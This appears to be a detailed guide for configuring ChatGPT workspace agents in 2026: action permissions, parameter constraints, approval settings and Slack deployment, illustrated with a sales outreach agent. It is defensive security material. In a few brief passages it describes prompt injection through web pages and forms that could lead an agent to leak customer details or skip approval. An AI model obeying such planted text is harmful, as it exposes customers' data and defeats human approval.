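Some apps don't offer settings for individual actions. In that case the admin can only allow or block the whole app.

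### Actions that an app adds later

Apps can gain new abilities after an organisation has approved them. On 8 April 2026, OpenAI gave its Outlook apps actions for sending email from shared mailboxes and deleting events from shared calendars, so an admin who reviewed those apps in March would not have reviewed these actions. In June, it added Slack actions for joining channels and uploading files.

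Where an app supports it, admins can choose one of three policies for actions the app adds later: enable them all, enable only those that read, or disable them until someone reviews them. ChatGPT preselects a policy based on the current actions an admin selects, but the admin can change it. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), selecting all of an app's read actions also selects automatic approval of future read actions, while selecting both read and write actions selects automatic approval of all future actions.

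"Disable new actions" applies only to actions introduced after an admin selects it. Suppose an admin ticks both boxes for an email app in April and switches to "Disable new actions" in October. Actions that are already on stay on, including any that were added automatically since April. To remove one, the admin has to find it in the list and turn it off.

Enabling only new read actions can still expose a lot of information. The April update to Outlook, for example, also let ChatGPT list and read messages in shared mailboxes. For apps that agents use through a shared login, "Disable new actions" is the best policy if someone reviews the new actions about once a month. Without that review, builders will be left waiting for useful features.

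### Limits on the details of a request

Enabling the send action lets an agent email anyone the account can write to. Constraints give finer control by limiting an action's parameters, the details the agent fills in each time, such as the recipient, subject or file name. Admins can set parameter constraints for the whole workspace, and builders can set action constraints for one agent.

In OpenAI's examples, an admin could restrict an email tool to recipients at approved domains, or let it search only messages from approved senders. A Google Drive tool could share files only within the company. For GitHub, where companies store code, OpenAI suggests the pattern `^openai\/.*`, which accepts any repository whose name starts with "openai/". Without the slash, the pattern would also accept a repository belonging to an unrelated account called "openai-tools".

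A constraint is a fixed check on the request, unlike a written instruction. OpenAI calls its enforcement deterministic, so a request with a forbidden address should fail no matter how persuasive the text that led the agent to it. The model can also consider the constraints before it calls the tool, which lets ChatGPT explain the limit and help the user rephrase the request. In an unattended run at 2 a.m., nobody is there to rephrase it, so the builder should check whether the agent skips only the forbidden lead or abandons the other leads too.

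An admin's constraint has to suit every team it covers. A rule that allows email only within the company would protect the finance department but make the sales team's outreach agent useless. OpenAI says Enterprise and Edu admins can use role-based controls for constraints, which may allow an exception for sales. In general, workspace-wide constraints are best for actions that no team should take, such as sharing files with personal email accounts, and builders can add any other constraints their own agents need.

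OpenAI describes parameter constraints as a feature for Enterprise admins but does not explain how to set them in its December instructions for admins. An organisation that wants to use them may have to ask its OpenAI representative.

### Turning a sentence into a rule

According to OpenAI, a builder can add a restriction without writing patterns, either by describing it in the conversation that creates the agent or by opening the connected app's settings, going to "Safety" and selecting "Add constraint". ChatGPT turns the description into a rule, which the builder reviews before adding it to the agent. Only some apps support this.

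Suppose the outreach agent's builder types "Only email people at our company" because every message during the trial should go to colleagues playing customers. The generated rule must be more specific than that sentence. It must list the actions it covers, which might include sending, replying and forwarding, and apply to the CC and BCC fields as well as the main recipient. It must also replace "our company" with actual domains, and the company may own more than one. A builder who checks only that the rule mentions email and the company's name will miss these details.

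It helps to word the sentence more exactly from the start: "For every action that sends email, allow a message only if all addresses in To, Cc and Bcc end in @medsupply.example."

### Testing a one-domain rule

The builder should then try to break the rule, using the testers' own addresses so that a mistake does no harm. The addresses below are placeholders. The tester approves every request from the agent, because a refusal would also stop the action and could be mistaken for the rule working.

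| Test | Should the email go? | Likely cause of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| To `ana@medsupply.example` | Yes | The rule names the wrong domain |
| To `ana@MEDSUPPLY.EXAMPLE` | Yes | The rule treats capitals as different letters |
| To `buyer@hospital.example` | No | The rule is not in force |
| To Ana, with a copy to the buyer | No | The rule checks only the main recipient |
| To `ana@medsupply.example.net` | No | The rule accepts the company's domain anywhere in the address |
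| To `ana@oldmedsupply.example` | No | The rule checks the last few letters and ignores the @ sign |
| Reply to a message from the buyer | No | The rule covers new messages but not replies |
| Save a draft to the buyer, then send it | No | The send action receives only the draft's number |

The draft test matters for this agent because the agent saves each email as a draft before sending it. Some email services send a draft by its ID, without repeating the recipient's address. A constraint on the recipient would then have nothing to check when the email is sent, so the builder would need to apply it to the action that creates the draft.

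A refusal in the chat is weak evidence that the fixed check works, because the model may have declined before making any request. On Enterprise and Edu, the tester can look in the logs for an attempted request. If there isn't one, the test didn't trigger the fixed check.

Even a correctly written rule checks only the address, not who receives mail sent to it. If `partners@medsupply.example` is a mailing list with outside members, a message to it will pass the rule and leave the company.

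After the trial, the outreach agent has to write to leads at hundreds of organisations, so the builder has to remove the one-domain rule. The builder can keep a rule that forbids copying anyone outside the company, if the email app supports it. That would stop the agent from copying one lead's details to a second outside address, but the agent could still send them to the wrong main recipient.

### What an app sends back

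Constraints limit an agent's requests but do not filter what the app returns. In OpenAI's example, a builder blocks the agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but the agent can still receive an email containing that word through another permitted search.

The outreach agent might search for the hospital's name and find a message headed "Confidential: lowest price we can accept". The agent never searched for the blocked word, but it now has the price in the material it uses to write to the hospital. Also blocking "secret" and "private" would not help, because a search for the hospital's name would still return the message.

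A constraint works better when it specifies what the agent may read. OpenAI gives the example of letting an agent read one particular Google Doc. The builder can open that document and see everything the agent would read, although anyone with edit access can change it later. Limiting an email search to approved senders is less exact because an approved sender can write about anything.

It is better to remove an agent's ability to search mailboxes. The outreach agent gets its leads from the customer database and only needs to write emails, so its builder can leave every action that reads mail turned off. An agent that needs to read mail should use a mailbox that never receives confidential messages.

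### Content restrictions for Drive, SharePoint, Teams and Outlook

For some apps, admins can restrict which content is accessible. OpenAI introduced these controls for live access to Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and Outlook email on 16 October 2026, in Enterprise workspaces where it has enabled them. SharePoint has similar controls. Several of these controls use Microsoft's sensitivity labels, which are tags such as "Confidential" on files, messages or teams.

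| App | What admins can restrict | What the controls miss |
|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | Whole shared drives, and separately each member's My Drive | Individual folders and files |
| SharePoint | Supported collections of sites, and content with selected labels | Sensitive content on an allowed site that nobody has labelled |
| Teams | Teams and the channels they own, by team or label | Ordinary one-to-one, group and meeting chats |
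| Outlook email | Messages with selected labels | Labels on attached files |

The effect of an empty list depends on the app. OpenAI warns that an empty list of allowed drives blocks every shared drive, whereas clearing the lists for Teams removes their restrictions.

These controls probably apply to workspace agents, because they restrict what comes through the live app and agents use the same apps. OpenAI also says the Teams controls apply alongside each user's Microsoft permissions, so an account with broad permissions should not get around them. In its June whitepaper, OpenAI said that new parts of ChatGPT would inherit the same admin and security controls for apps once they became generally available to Enterprise customers. Workspace agents reached that stage in May.

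However, OpenAI has not confirmed this for agents specifically. Its help pages for SharePoint and Google Drive each answer a question about using the app in a workspace agent. Both answers say that an action may need different authorisation or approval there and that readers should confirm the agent supports it, but neither mentions content restrictions.

To test a block on a shared drive, an admin can put one dummy document in an allowed drive and another in the blocked drive, each containing an invented phrase. The account the agent uses must be able to open both documents in Google Drive, or the account's own permissions could hide the blocked one. The admin then starts a new run and asks the agent to find each phrase. If the agent will also run on a schedule, the admin should repeat the test in a scheduled run. The company should keep sensitive drives out of the account's reach until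 the blocked document stays hidden in every test.

None of these controls covers the customer database, where the outreach agent does most of its reading. The service account's own permissions have to limit what the agent can do there.

### Custom MCP servers

OpenAI does not verify custom MCP servers, and an organisation that uses one also has to check how it controls access. If the outreach agent looks up prices through an in-house server, for example, the server's configuration determines whether users must log in, and its code determines which prices each user can see.

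A tool's design also affects how easily an admin can limit it. A tool that accepts a product code and returns a price is easy to understand and limit. A tool that accepts any database query is much harder, because ChatGPT handles every query as the same "run query" action, whether it looks up a price or deletes the price list. An admin who wants to allow only lookups has no separate delete action to turn off.

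OpenAI says it screens prompts for custom servers, blocks known malicious domains and monitors requests. It also says an admin must approve new or changed tools before anyone can use them. These measures may catch known attacks or a suspicious change, but they cannot establish that a supplier's server does only what the supplier describes. For example, a price tool could return correct prices for months while keeping a copy of every request.

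OpenAI therefore tells customers to treat any data they send to a custom server as shared outside the company's ChatGPT environment. This applies even if the workspace stores its data in a chosen region, because the region setting does not cover the server. Parameter constraints also work on custom servers, so they can reduce the data that leaves. If the price tool accepts only an eight-digit product code, the agent cannot include the hospital's name.

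Secure tunnels and mutual TLS help protect connections to a company's internal servers, but neither would block a harmful request from the company's own agent. A secure tunnel lets ChatGPT reach an internal server without exposing it to the public internet. Mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity, lets the server confirm that a request came from ChatGPT.

Admins should also check who can add these servers. In June, OpenAI said that only workspace owners and admins could add custom apps, through a beta feature called Developer Mode. By December, it said that "authorized members" could add them too, depending on the plan and the workspace's policy. In its security overview, OpenAI recommends enabling Developer Mode or approved MCP connections only for the builder groups that need them.

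### A minimal permission set for the outreach agent

The agent has to read new leads, research them, score them, write to them and record the result. It can do this with three connections and one attached file.

| Resource | Turn on | Leave off | Further limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Search and read leads; update a lead | Create, delete, export and bulk edit | Service account restricted to the 600 open leads and, if the database allows it, to the score, status and last-contact fields |
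| Email | Create a draft; send | Search, read, forward and delete; change mailbox settings | One sales address as the sender; no outside addresses in the copy fields |
| Web search | Search | – | Instructions not to include a lead's personal details in searches |
| Scoring criteria | One file attached to the agent | The Google Drive and SharePoint apps | Only the agent's editors can replace the file |

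Attaching the scoring criteria removes the need for a file app, but someone must upload a new copy when the criteria change. If the sales team revises them every week, connecting the agent to that single document is more practical.

Web search has the weakest limits in the table. OpenAI describes action constraints for apps but lists web search as a separate kind of tool, so only an instruction limits how the agent uses it. Even when every email rule works, a search query can send a lead's details outside the company, for instance after a prompt injection on a website the agent reads. A cautious company could give the research to a separate agent that has web search but no access to the customer database, and have a salesperson pass on the results.

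The send action deserves a separate decision. If salespeople always finish the overnight emails in the morning, the overnight copy of the agent needs only the action that creates drafts. The builder can turn off sending in that copy and keep it in the one salespeople start during the day.

It is better to start with the actions in the table and add another only when a real run fails without it than to turn on extra actions in advance, as builders often do. The failed run shows which action the agent needs and for what.

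## Setting when the agent must ask for approval

The outreach agent has to email hospitals, so its builder can't turn sending off, but a particular email might quote the wrong price or reach a buyer who has asked for no more contact. An approval request lets a person review the action before it happens and decide whether to allow it.

### The three settings

The builder sets approval separately for each app connected to the agent. In November 2026, OpenAI described three settings for an app's write actions:

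- **Always ask** is the default. The run pauses before every write action.
- **Never ask** lets the agent carry out write actions without pausing.
- **Custom approval** lets the builder choose for specific write actions. The outreach agent could save drafts freely but ask before sending.

Only some apps offer the second and third settings. With the others, the builder has to either let the agent ask for approval before every change or leave out the write actions.

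None of the settings cover read actions, so if the agent reads the wrong hospital's record, a salesperson may have no chance to notice until the agent asks for approval to send an email.

OpenAI does not explain how these settings apply to write actions added to an app later. After an app update, the builder should check the agent's settings to see whether any new action can run without approval.

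### Written instructions to ask first

Builders can also add approval requirements in the conversation that creates the agent. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents* (2026), a training page published on launch day, doing so changes the agent's instructions. One example there is a sales agent with the rule "no direct outreach without approval".

An approval rule in the agent's instructions works only if the model follows it. OpenAI's June guide to API triggers distinguishes these instructions, which tell the agent whether to act at once or ask first, from the app's setup, which determines whether a write needs approval.

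If the builder types "Ask me before emailing anyone" but sets the email app to Never ask, the agent will usually write something like "Shall I send this?" and wait. But if it overlooks the instruction, or is misled by a claim in a web form that the sales manager has already approved the message, no approval setting will stop the email. If the builder instead tells the agent to send immediately but sets the app to Always ask, the run should still pause.

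To find out whether the approval setting or the written instruction is making the agent ask, the builder can duplicate the agent, delete the approval instruction from the copy and tell the copy to email a colleague. If the copy sends the email without asking for approval, the original was relying on the instruction alone. Instructions are still useful for conditions that the settings can't express, such as requiring approval only for discounts above 5 per cent.

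### One request, from proposal to decision

Under Always ask, the hospital's enquiry produces three requests: one for the draft, one for sending the email and one for the database update.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a card that appears in ordinary conversations, naming the app and the proposed action, with buttons to allow or deny it. An agent's request probably looks similar, but OpenAI does not say whether the card shows the whole email or lets the person edit it. If the salesperson can only allow or deny, they would have to deny the email and ask for another version just to change one sentence. Under Always ask, they would then have to approve the new version twice, once to save it and once to send it.

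Approval is almost meaningless if the approval card shows too little detail. For example, if the email service sends drafts by ID, the request to send might contain only that ID. If the card doesn't show the recipient and text, the builder should look for a send action that includes the full message. If there isn't one, the agent should also ask before saving the draft, or leave the sending to a salesperson.

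The person running the agent normally approves its actions, since OpenAI refers to "end users" doing so. OpenAI describes no way to send the request to a manager or require a second person's approval. A salesperson who asks the agent to email a hospital an offer of 30 per cent off can therefore approve that email too. If large discounts need a manager's consent, the company can turn off the agent's send action and have the manager send those emails from the drafts folder. This works only if salespeople can't send from that mailbox themselves.

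In an ordinary conversation, ChatGPT does not perform an action if the user chooses "Deny". OpenAI does not document what a workspace agent does after a denial. It might end the run, go on to the next lead or propose a slightly different email. The builder can tell the agent to drop a denied email and mark the lead for a salesperson, but marking the lead is also a write action and may need approval.

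### When nobody answers

OpenAI gives no time limit for an approval request and does not say whether anyone gets a reminder. *Trigger workspace agent runs*, OpenAI's documentation for programs that start agents, lists a "suspended" status for a run that is waiting for "an external action or tool". This may include waiting for approval, but the list has no status for a refused or expired request.

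A program monitoring the outreach agent may therefore be unable to distinguish a suspended run that is waiting for a salesperson from one that is waiting for a slow database. It also shouldn't treat "completed" as proof that the email was sent, because a run might complete after someone refuses the email.

Requiring approval is a bigger problem for scheduled runs, because there may be nobody at the screen to give it. OpenAI does not say whether a scheduled run that needs approval waits, skips the action or fails. If a run started through the API produces no output, OpenAI tells builders to check whether a write action needed approval. This suggests that an action can fail to happen without the program that started the run receiving an error.

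Glean, which also offers workplace agents, is more explicit about its own product. Its confirmations apply only to interactive sessions in its web app. Scheduled and background agents can use a small set of write actions, which run without confirmation. This is not necessarily safer, but builders know before launch that no one will be asked to approve those actions.

A proposed action can become outdated while it awaits approval. Suppose the agent proposes an email on Friday evening and a salesperson finds the request on Monday morning. If the hospital has phoned a colleague in the meantime, approving the email sends the buyer an outdated answer. Anyone answering an old request should check the customer's record first.

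It is better if the agent can process overnight leads without waiting for approval. The draft-only copy can do this if the builder also lets it save drafts and update records without asking.

The builder can settle most of the open questions in an afternoon and a night, using colleagues' addresses and a dummy record:

| Test | What to note |
|---|---|
| Approve a draft and then the email | Whether the card shows the recipient, the sending account and the full text |
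| Refuse an email | Whether the agent stops, continues with other work or proposes the email again |
| Leave a request unanswered overnight | Whether it is still open in the morning and whether anyone received a notice |
| Schedule a run that has to send an email | Whether it waits, skips the email or fails, and where any request appears |
| Ask a colleague to answer the request | Whether anyone except the person who started the run can do so |

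Passing these tests in ChatGPT is no guarantee for Slack, where a whole channel may be able to start the agent.

### Who has the last word

Controls "set by the agent's builder" determine when end users must approve an agent's actions, according to OpenAI's December 2026 guidance for admins. The July edition, which survives under the Malay title *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, gives the same rule. As of that December, OpenAI had documented no setting that lets an admin forbid the "Never ask" option. The role permissions for agents cover who may use, build and publish them, but not when they must ask for approval.

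OpenAI's *Scale your team with workspace agents*, a product page still online in early December, gave a different impression. It said that admins define "approval checkpoints". But it still called the agents a research preview more than six months after OpenAI had made them generally available. The help pages are more recent and more specific, so they are better evidence.

OpenAI's May demonstration video is harder to interpret. traeai's *Workspace agents in ChatGPT*, a machine-generated summary with timestamped quotations, reports the presenter saying that builders determine which actions an agent may take. The presenter then included confirmation requests for actions that ChatGPT "deems consequential" among the things admins can govern across the workspace. That phrase fits the approval settings for ordinary conversations better than the settings for agents, which don't depend on how consequential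 an action is. The presenter may have been describing the conversation settings, although the video was about agents.

OpenAI also did not clearly separate admin controls from builder controls in its release notes of 22 May. Under the heading of new admin controls and visibility, it announced that agent builders could set safeguards on the actions agents take.

In about August, OpenAI wrote that agents' separate safety settings "remain subject to workspace policies", without naming the policies. It probably meant the limits on apps and actions, so if an admin turns off sending for the workspace, an agent set to Never ask shouldn't be able to send either. But OpenAI could also have meant a control it has not described. An admin can check whether the workspace can block Never ask by having a test builder try to select it and by asking OpenAI's support team.

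Without such a control, an admin who wants a person to approve every outside email has only indirect options. The strictest is to turn off the send action, but this may also stop salespeople from sending email through ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The admin can also let only reviewers publish agents. A reviewer can then reject an agent set to "Never ask" before its release, although an editor may be able to change the setting in a later version. On Enterprise and Edu, OpenAI says the Compliance API exposes each agent's full configuration. If that includes approval settings, the security team can search for agents set to "Never ask" and contact their builders.

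### Approval in ordinary ChatGPT conversations

Admins use a setting called App permissions to control approval when employees use apps in ordinary conversations. The setting has a default for the whole workspace and can differ for individual apps. On 8 June 2026, App permissions replaced a control called Action consent, and OpenAI has changed the new setting's options twice since then.

| Date | Options OpenAI listed, strictest first |
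|---|---|
| 8 June 2026 | Always ask; Any changes; Important actions (the default) |
| July 2026 | Always ask; Any changes; Important actions; Never ask |
| Late August to December 2026 | Always ask; Allow read actions; Allow low-risk actions; Allow all actions |

The current names appear to correspond to the July options in order. "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT fetch information without approval but requires approval for changes, as "Any changes" presumably did. "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make some changes without approval. This is close to "Important actions", under which ChatGPT asked before doing anything that could have a meaningful outside effect, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo.

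In an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, "Always ask" covers reading as well as changes, but for workspace agents OpenAI describes it only as a setting for write actions. An admin who knows the first meaning could easily be misled into assuming that the outreach agent asks before it opens customer records.

An admin could overlook that choosing Always ask for the email app in App permissions doesn't cover emails sent by agents, which have their own settings. A salesperson who asks ChatGPT to send one email would see an approval request, but an outreach agent set to Never ask could send 25 emails without one. Employees can also call an agent into an ordinary conversation by typing @ and its name. The agent's own settings presumably still apply there, but this is worth testing with a harmless action.

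OpenAI is more cautious about removing approval from conversations than from agents. Its standard workspace-wide menu does not include "Allow all actions", which only some individual apps offer, although older configurations may differ. Employees in a managed workspace also cannot permanently waive approval with an "Always allow" button. But an employee who builds an agent can choose "Never ask", where the app supports it, for everyone who uses that agent.

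### Approval by risk or by type of action

With "Allow low-risk actions", whether the agent must ask for approval depends on an assessment of each action, whereas with Custom approval for agents it depends on the type of action the builder selected.

Assessing the risk of each action can spare people many pointless approval requests. In an ordinary conversation, an employee might ask ChatGPT to rename a private file and then share it with a supplier. Only the second action deserves much attention. Employees can't be expected to set a rule for every possible action in advance, and they are there to answer if ChatGPT asks unexpectedly.

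The drawback is that nobody can predict exactly when ChatGPT will ask for approval, because OpenAI does not publish a threshold. OpenAI only gives examples of actions that may need more review, such as sending messages, editing records, changing who has access, making purchases and sharing health or financial information. Updating a lead's score is an edit to a record, so it might need approval, but it might also pass as low-risk. ChatGPT may also deny a higher-risk action instead of asking.

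With approval by type, the builder knows that every email will produce a request and no saved draft will. This predictability helps when an agent repeats the same few steps all day, especially if some runs are unattended. But a harmless reply is treated the same as an email with a confidential price list. Action constraints can make the rule more selective, for example by limiting which addresses the agent may write to.

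When approval depends on the type of action and the builder can't choose which types need it, users can face repeated requests to confirm routine changes. *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, describes an example. ChatGPT asked the user for confirmation every time it updated a page's properties in Notion, even though the user always approved these changes. The user proposed permanent approval for one action, approval for selected pages, or approval for bulk edits over the next 30 minutes. A workspace agent can already do something like the first with Custom approval, and something like the second with an action constraint if the Notion app supports it. OpenAI describes no equivalent of the 30-minute approval.

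### Choosing which actions need approval

A write action should need approval if it can't be completely undone, if it reaches anyone outside the company, if it can spend money or commit the company to a price, or if it can reveal sensitive data. The builder can make an exception where a firm limit elsewhere removes the danger.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Outside recipient? | Money? | Sensitive data? | Setting |
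|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft | Yes, by deleting it | No | Not until someone sends it | Stays in the sales mailbox | No approval |
| Update a lead's score, status or contact date | Yes, if the database keeps old values | No | No | No new people can see it | No approval |
| Send an email | No | Yes | It may quote a price | It may include another customer's details | Approval |

The answers depend on what happens after the action, which may not be clear from its name. The calendar may email invitations to guests as soon as the agent creates an event, so the action can be harder to reverse than it looks. Changing a lead's status to "qualified" in the customer database may trigger an automatic welcome email. Before allowing an action without approval, the builder should ask the administrator of the connected service whether it triggers anything else. A status change that sends an email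 needs the same approval setting as the send action.

The "Never ask" setting is reasonable when every write action enabled in an app passes this test. A good candidate is an agent that adds figures each Friday to one internal document with version history. OpenAI similarly advises builders using API triggers to approve only low-risk writes automatically, and to require approval for sensitive ones until they have reviewed the workflow with its business owner.

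### How many requests the outreach agent makes

The agent's 40 database updates, 40 saved drafts and 25 sent emails create very different approval workloads depending on the setting. The figures are based on one request per action and no corrections. The third column divides the requests among five salespeople.

| Setting | Requests a day | Requests per salesperson | Changes made without asking |
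|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask for both apps | 105 | 21 | 0 |
| Ask before saving drafts and sending | 65 | 13 | 40 |
| Ask only before sending | 25 | 5 | 80 |
| Never ask for both apps | 0 | 0 | 105 |

If one person handled every approval request in an eight-hour day, Always ask would interrupt them about every four and a half minutes. Three-quarters of those requests would concern a draft or a database field that someone could correct later. Asking only before sending reduces the interruptions to one every 19 minutes, and a person still approves every email the agent sends. To set this up, the builder chooses Never ask for the database and Custom approval for the email app.

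The 65-request option clearly takes more time, though whether people catch more mistakes with fewer requests is a separate question. The extra time is worthwhile mainly if the card for sending doesn't show the email's text.

It makes sense to begin with Always ask and count the refusals for each action. After ten working days, the team will have answered requests for 400 database updates and 250 emails. Even if it found nothing wrong with any of them, a common statistical rule of thumb puts the true error rate at up to three divided by the number checked, which is 0.75 per cent for the updates and 1.2 per cent for the emails.

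At the agent's daily volumes, either rate would mean about one mistake every three working days. A salesperson can correct a wrong score when they notice it, so the company could reasonably stop requiring approval for updates. But customers would read six or seven wrong emails a month before anyone could correct them, so the clean trial isn't enough to justify dropping approval for emails. The estimate assumes that reviewers noticed every error and that future leads will resemble those in the trial, so the builder should return to Always ask for a while after changing the agent's model, instructions or source of leads.

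## Running an agent in Slack

An agent's owner can connect it to a Slack channel, where colleagues start it by posting a message. A salesperson who runs the outreach agent in ChatGPT also answers its approval requests in ChatGPT. In Slack, a dozen people may follow the same run in one thread, and OpenAI explains how to connect the agent much more clearly than it explains who may approve the agent's actions.

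### Setting up the connection

OpenAI has several similarly named integrations between ChatGPT and Slack. The ordinary Slack app lets ChatGPT search Slack or act in it. OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT* distinguishes this app from @ChatGPT, an assistant that employees mention inside Slack. Workspace agents need two more apps: "Workspace Agents in Slack", which an admin enables in ChatGPT, and "ChatGPT Agents", which someone installs in Slack.

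OpenAI's *Deploy ChatGPT workspace agents to Slack* covers the admins' part of the setup, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack* covers the rest:

1. Someone installs the ChatGPT Agents app in Slack, which requires a paid Slack plan. A Slack admin may have to approve it. Slack's *Understand app permissions* explains that apps can generally view information, post information and perform actions, so the admin should check which of these the app requests.
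2. A ChatGPT admin enables Workspace Agents in Slack for the roles that need it. OpenAI's admin guide puts this before the Slack installation, but agents need both.
3. A Slack admin lets all members manage user groups.
4. The agent's owner connects the Slack workspace and chooses a handle, the name people type after @ to call the agent. No other user group there can have the same name.
5. The owner chooses a channel. If it is private, someone must first add the ChatGPT Agents app under the channel's Integrations tab.
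6. The owner chooses which messages the agent answers and can add instructions that apply only in that channel.

The third step is necessary because each handle is a Slack user group, which normally lets one mention notify a list of people. The permission also covers user groups that aren't agents' handles, so if the company uses a group such as @finance-managers for urgent alerts, more employees may now be able to change who gets them. OpenAI's main help page says only that builders "may need" this permission, but the admin guide requires it for all Slack users.

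Slack Enterprise Grid, which joins several Slack workspaces under one organisation, needs approval at two levels. A Slack administrator first approves the app for the whole organisation, then adds it to each workspace where people will use agents and checks the user group permission there. Builders must then connect ChatGPT to one of those workspaces. If they choose the organisation instead, the connection can look valid but fail when ChatGPT tries to create the handle. Without the organisation-wide approval, agents may work with "reduced capabilities", but OpenAI does not specify which ones.

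### Which messages start a run

The owner can set the agent to respond to "all relevant messages" or only when someone mentions its handle. The first option suits a help channel where employees ask questions. OpenAI also describes this option as responding to "every message", but "relevant" suggests that the agent decides which messages need a reply.

This is risky for an agent that can send email. Suppose a salesperson writes to a colleague, "Someone should tell the hospital that delivery has slipped to March." The outreach agent could treat this as a request and propose an email, or send one if the builder has turned approval off.

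Requiring a mention prevents most such accidents, but it may not prevent them in a thread where someone has already mentioned the agent. Since 28 May 2026, agents have been able to answer relevant follow-up messages in a thread, and builders can choose whether they do. Requiring a new mention each time is safer for the outreach agent.

### One login and one memory for the channel

An agent in Slack must use shared connections because, according to OpenAI, Slack cannot pause a run for each person to log in. The builder has to switch any personal connections to shared ones before adding a Slack channel, which may also change how the agent works in ChatGPT. If salespeople use the agent through their own mailboxes, the builder should duplicate it and connect only the copy to Slack.

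Restrictions on who can use the agent may not carry over to Slack either. OpenAI says that role-based controls for workspace agents "apply in ChatGPT", where people can see and run only the agents they have permission to access, but it does not say the same about Slack. For Enterprise Grid, it says that users can invoke any agent added to one of their Slack workspaces. Taken literally, this could include people outside the agent's channel. If an owner has shared the outreach agent with eight salespeople, other people may still be able to use it in Slack.

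The channel also has one memory, separate from the agent's memories in ChatGPT. If a salesperson tells the agent that the hospital can spend $80,000, the agent may use that figure a month later when it answers someone else, including a person who has just joined. A false correction can spread the same way. The builder's tests in ChatGPT won't reveal either problem because they use a different memory.

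OpenAI says workspace owners can view an agent's memory files in the admin console. On Enterprise and Edu, the logs also record when an agent reads, writes or deletes a memory. It makes sense to check the files before adding anyone new to a channel where people have discussed prices.

### Whether the agent asks for approval in Slack

At launch, OpenAI said that agents "ask for approval when needed" and that teams could use them in ChatGPT or Slack. According to its guide to the Slack app, agents can send emails and update documents "without ever leaving Slack". Write actions require approval by default, so it is reasonable to conclude that the agent asks for approval in the Slack thread.

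OpenAI's help pages for workspace agents and their Slack app do not describe an approval request in Slack. The launch announcement's Slack picture shows an agent answering a question about customer feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils Workspace Agents, a successor to custom GPTs for enterprises* (2026) reported the "Always ask" default but did not explain how it works in a channel.

Summaries of OpenAI's demonstrations also leave it unclear how approval works in Slack. *Workspace Agents in ChatGPT: Admin and Builder Controls* (2026), a third-party summary, describes a prompt that asks for the user's approval before a consequential action, but does not specify whether it appears in Slack. *Building Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* (2026), a summary of another demonstration, describes an agent that takes software requests in Slack and creates tasks for the IT team in Jira, a work-tracking system.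 Creating a task is a write action, but the summary mentions no approval request at that point.

Approval inside Slack is possible. Relevance AI's *Slack Tool Approval* (2026) announced it for the company's own agents in January. A builder turns it on in the agent's Slack trigger, and the request then shows the tool, the details the agent would send to it, and buttons to approve or reject. OpenAI may have a similar feature that it has not documented, but a company should not let an agent send email on that assumption.

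OpenAI also has not documented whether any channel member, only the person who made the request, or only the builder can approve an action. A requester-only rule would be closest to what happens in ChatGPT. OpenAI can apparently identify the requester, since VentureBeat described a launch screenshot in which the activity feed named the user behind a run in a sales channel, but recording that name does not prevent other people from approving the action.

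Scheduled posts have no requester. The outreach agent could post a list of new leads every Monday, and the post itself probably needs no approval, since OpenAI describes agents that reply automatically in help channels. But if the same run also emails the leads, and only the requester can approve emails, there might be nobody to approve them. OpenAI does not say whether the approval request would go to the person who created the schedule.

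### An example with 12 people

Suppose the outreach agent works in a channel of 12 people and can send email from the shared sales address. The members are the sales manager who built the agent, eight salespeople, two finance employees whose ChatGPT roles don't let them use agents, and a consultant from an outside agency who has a Slack guest account. One of the salespeople asks the agent to email the hospital.

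| Channel member | Can start an action? | Can see the agent's reply? | Might approve this email? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales manager who built the agent | Yes | Yes | If any member or the builder can |
| Salesperson who asked | Yes | Yes | If any member or the requester can |
| Seven other salespeople | Yes | Yes | If any member can |
| Two finance employees | Possibly, if ChatGPT roles don't apply in Slack | Yes | If any member can |
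| Outside consultant | Not documented; assume so until a test shows otherwise | Yes | If any member can |

The reply column covers only what the agent posts in the channel. The email goes to the hospital and stays in the sales mailbox, so most people in the channel see only the agent's account of what it sent.

If any member can approve, the consultant could authorise an email in the company's name. Letting only the requester approve would stop the consultant from approving a salesperson's email, but if the agent answers guests, the consultant could ask for a different email and approve that one. Letting only the builder approve would prevent both, but every request would go to the sales manager, even on the manager's days off.

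None of these rules would protect the customer database, because searching it is a read action. If the agent answers guests, the consultant could ask it for the phone number of any of the 600 open leads. Even if the agent ignores guests, the consultant can read the answers it gives to salespeople.

OpenAI recommends that builders who connect a personal account use a trusted channel that contains only company employees. This is sensible for service accounts too. The sales manager should either remove the guest or move the agent to another channel, and should turn off the agent's send action until a test shows who can approve an email.

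### Testing approval in a channel

An admin can test this in a private channel with the builder, two employees and a guest account that the company controls. The test agent should use invented customer records and be able to email only the admin. The builder sets the email app to Always ask and sets the agent to reply only when mentioned.

1. An employee asks the agent to email the admin. Note whether the request appears in the thread, in a private message, in ChatGPT or nowhere, and whether it shows the recipient and full text. If the email arrives without any request, turn off sending.
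2. Before the employee answers, the second employee tries to approve the request. Repeat this with the builder and then the guest, using a new request each time.
3. The guest asks for an email and tries to approve it. If the agent replies at all, it does not ignore guests.
4. An admin removes one employee's permission to use agents in ChatGPT and waits five minutes. That employee then mentions the agent in the test channel. Another employee mentions it in a different channel.
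5. The builder schedules a run in the channel that has to send an email. The next morning, the admin checks the mailbox, the thread and the run's history in ChatGPT.
6. On Enterprise or Edu, the admin checks whom the logs name as the person who started each run, and whether they also name the person who approved the email.

Looking in the mailbox after each refusal is important because the email's absence is stronger evidence than a Slack message saying the agent has cancelled it.

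### How @ChatGPT differs

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI released @ChatGPT for Enterprise customers in Slack and Microsoft Teams. Slack's app marketplace listing, *ChatGPT*, also includes Business customers. @ChatGPT is a single assistant for the organisation, and an admin rather than an employee writes its instructions and configures its connections to company tools.

| | Workspace agent in Slack | @ChatGPT in Slack |
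|---|---|---|
| Who configures it | The agent's builder | An admin |
| Accounts it uses | Shared connections only | Connections set by the admin and, for some requests, the requester's own apps |
| Slack guests | No documented block | It does not respond to them |
| Slack Connect channels, which companies share with each other | No documented block | Not supported |
| Memory | One for each channel | None at launch |
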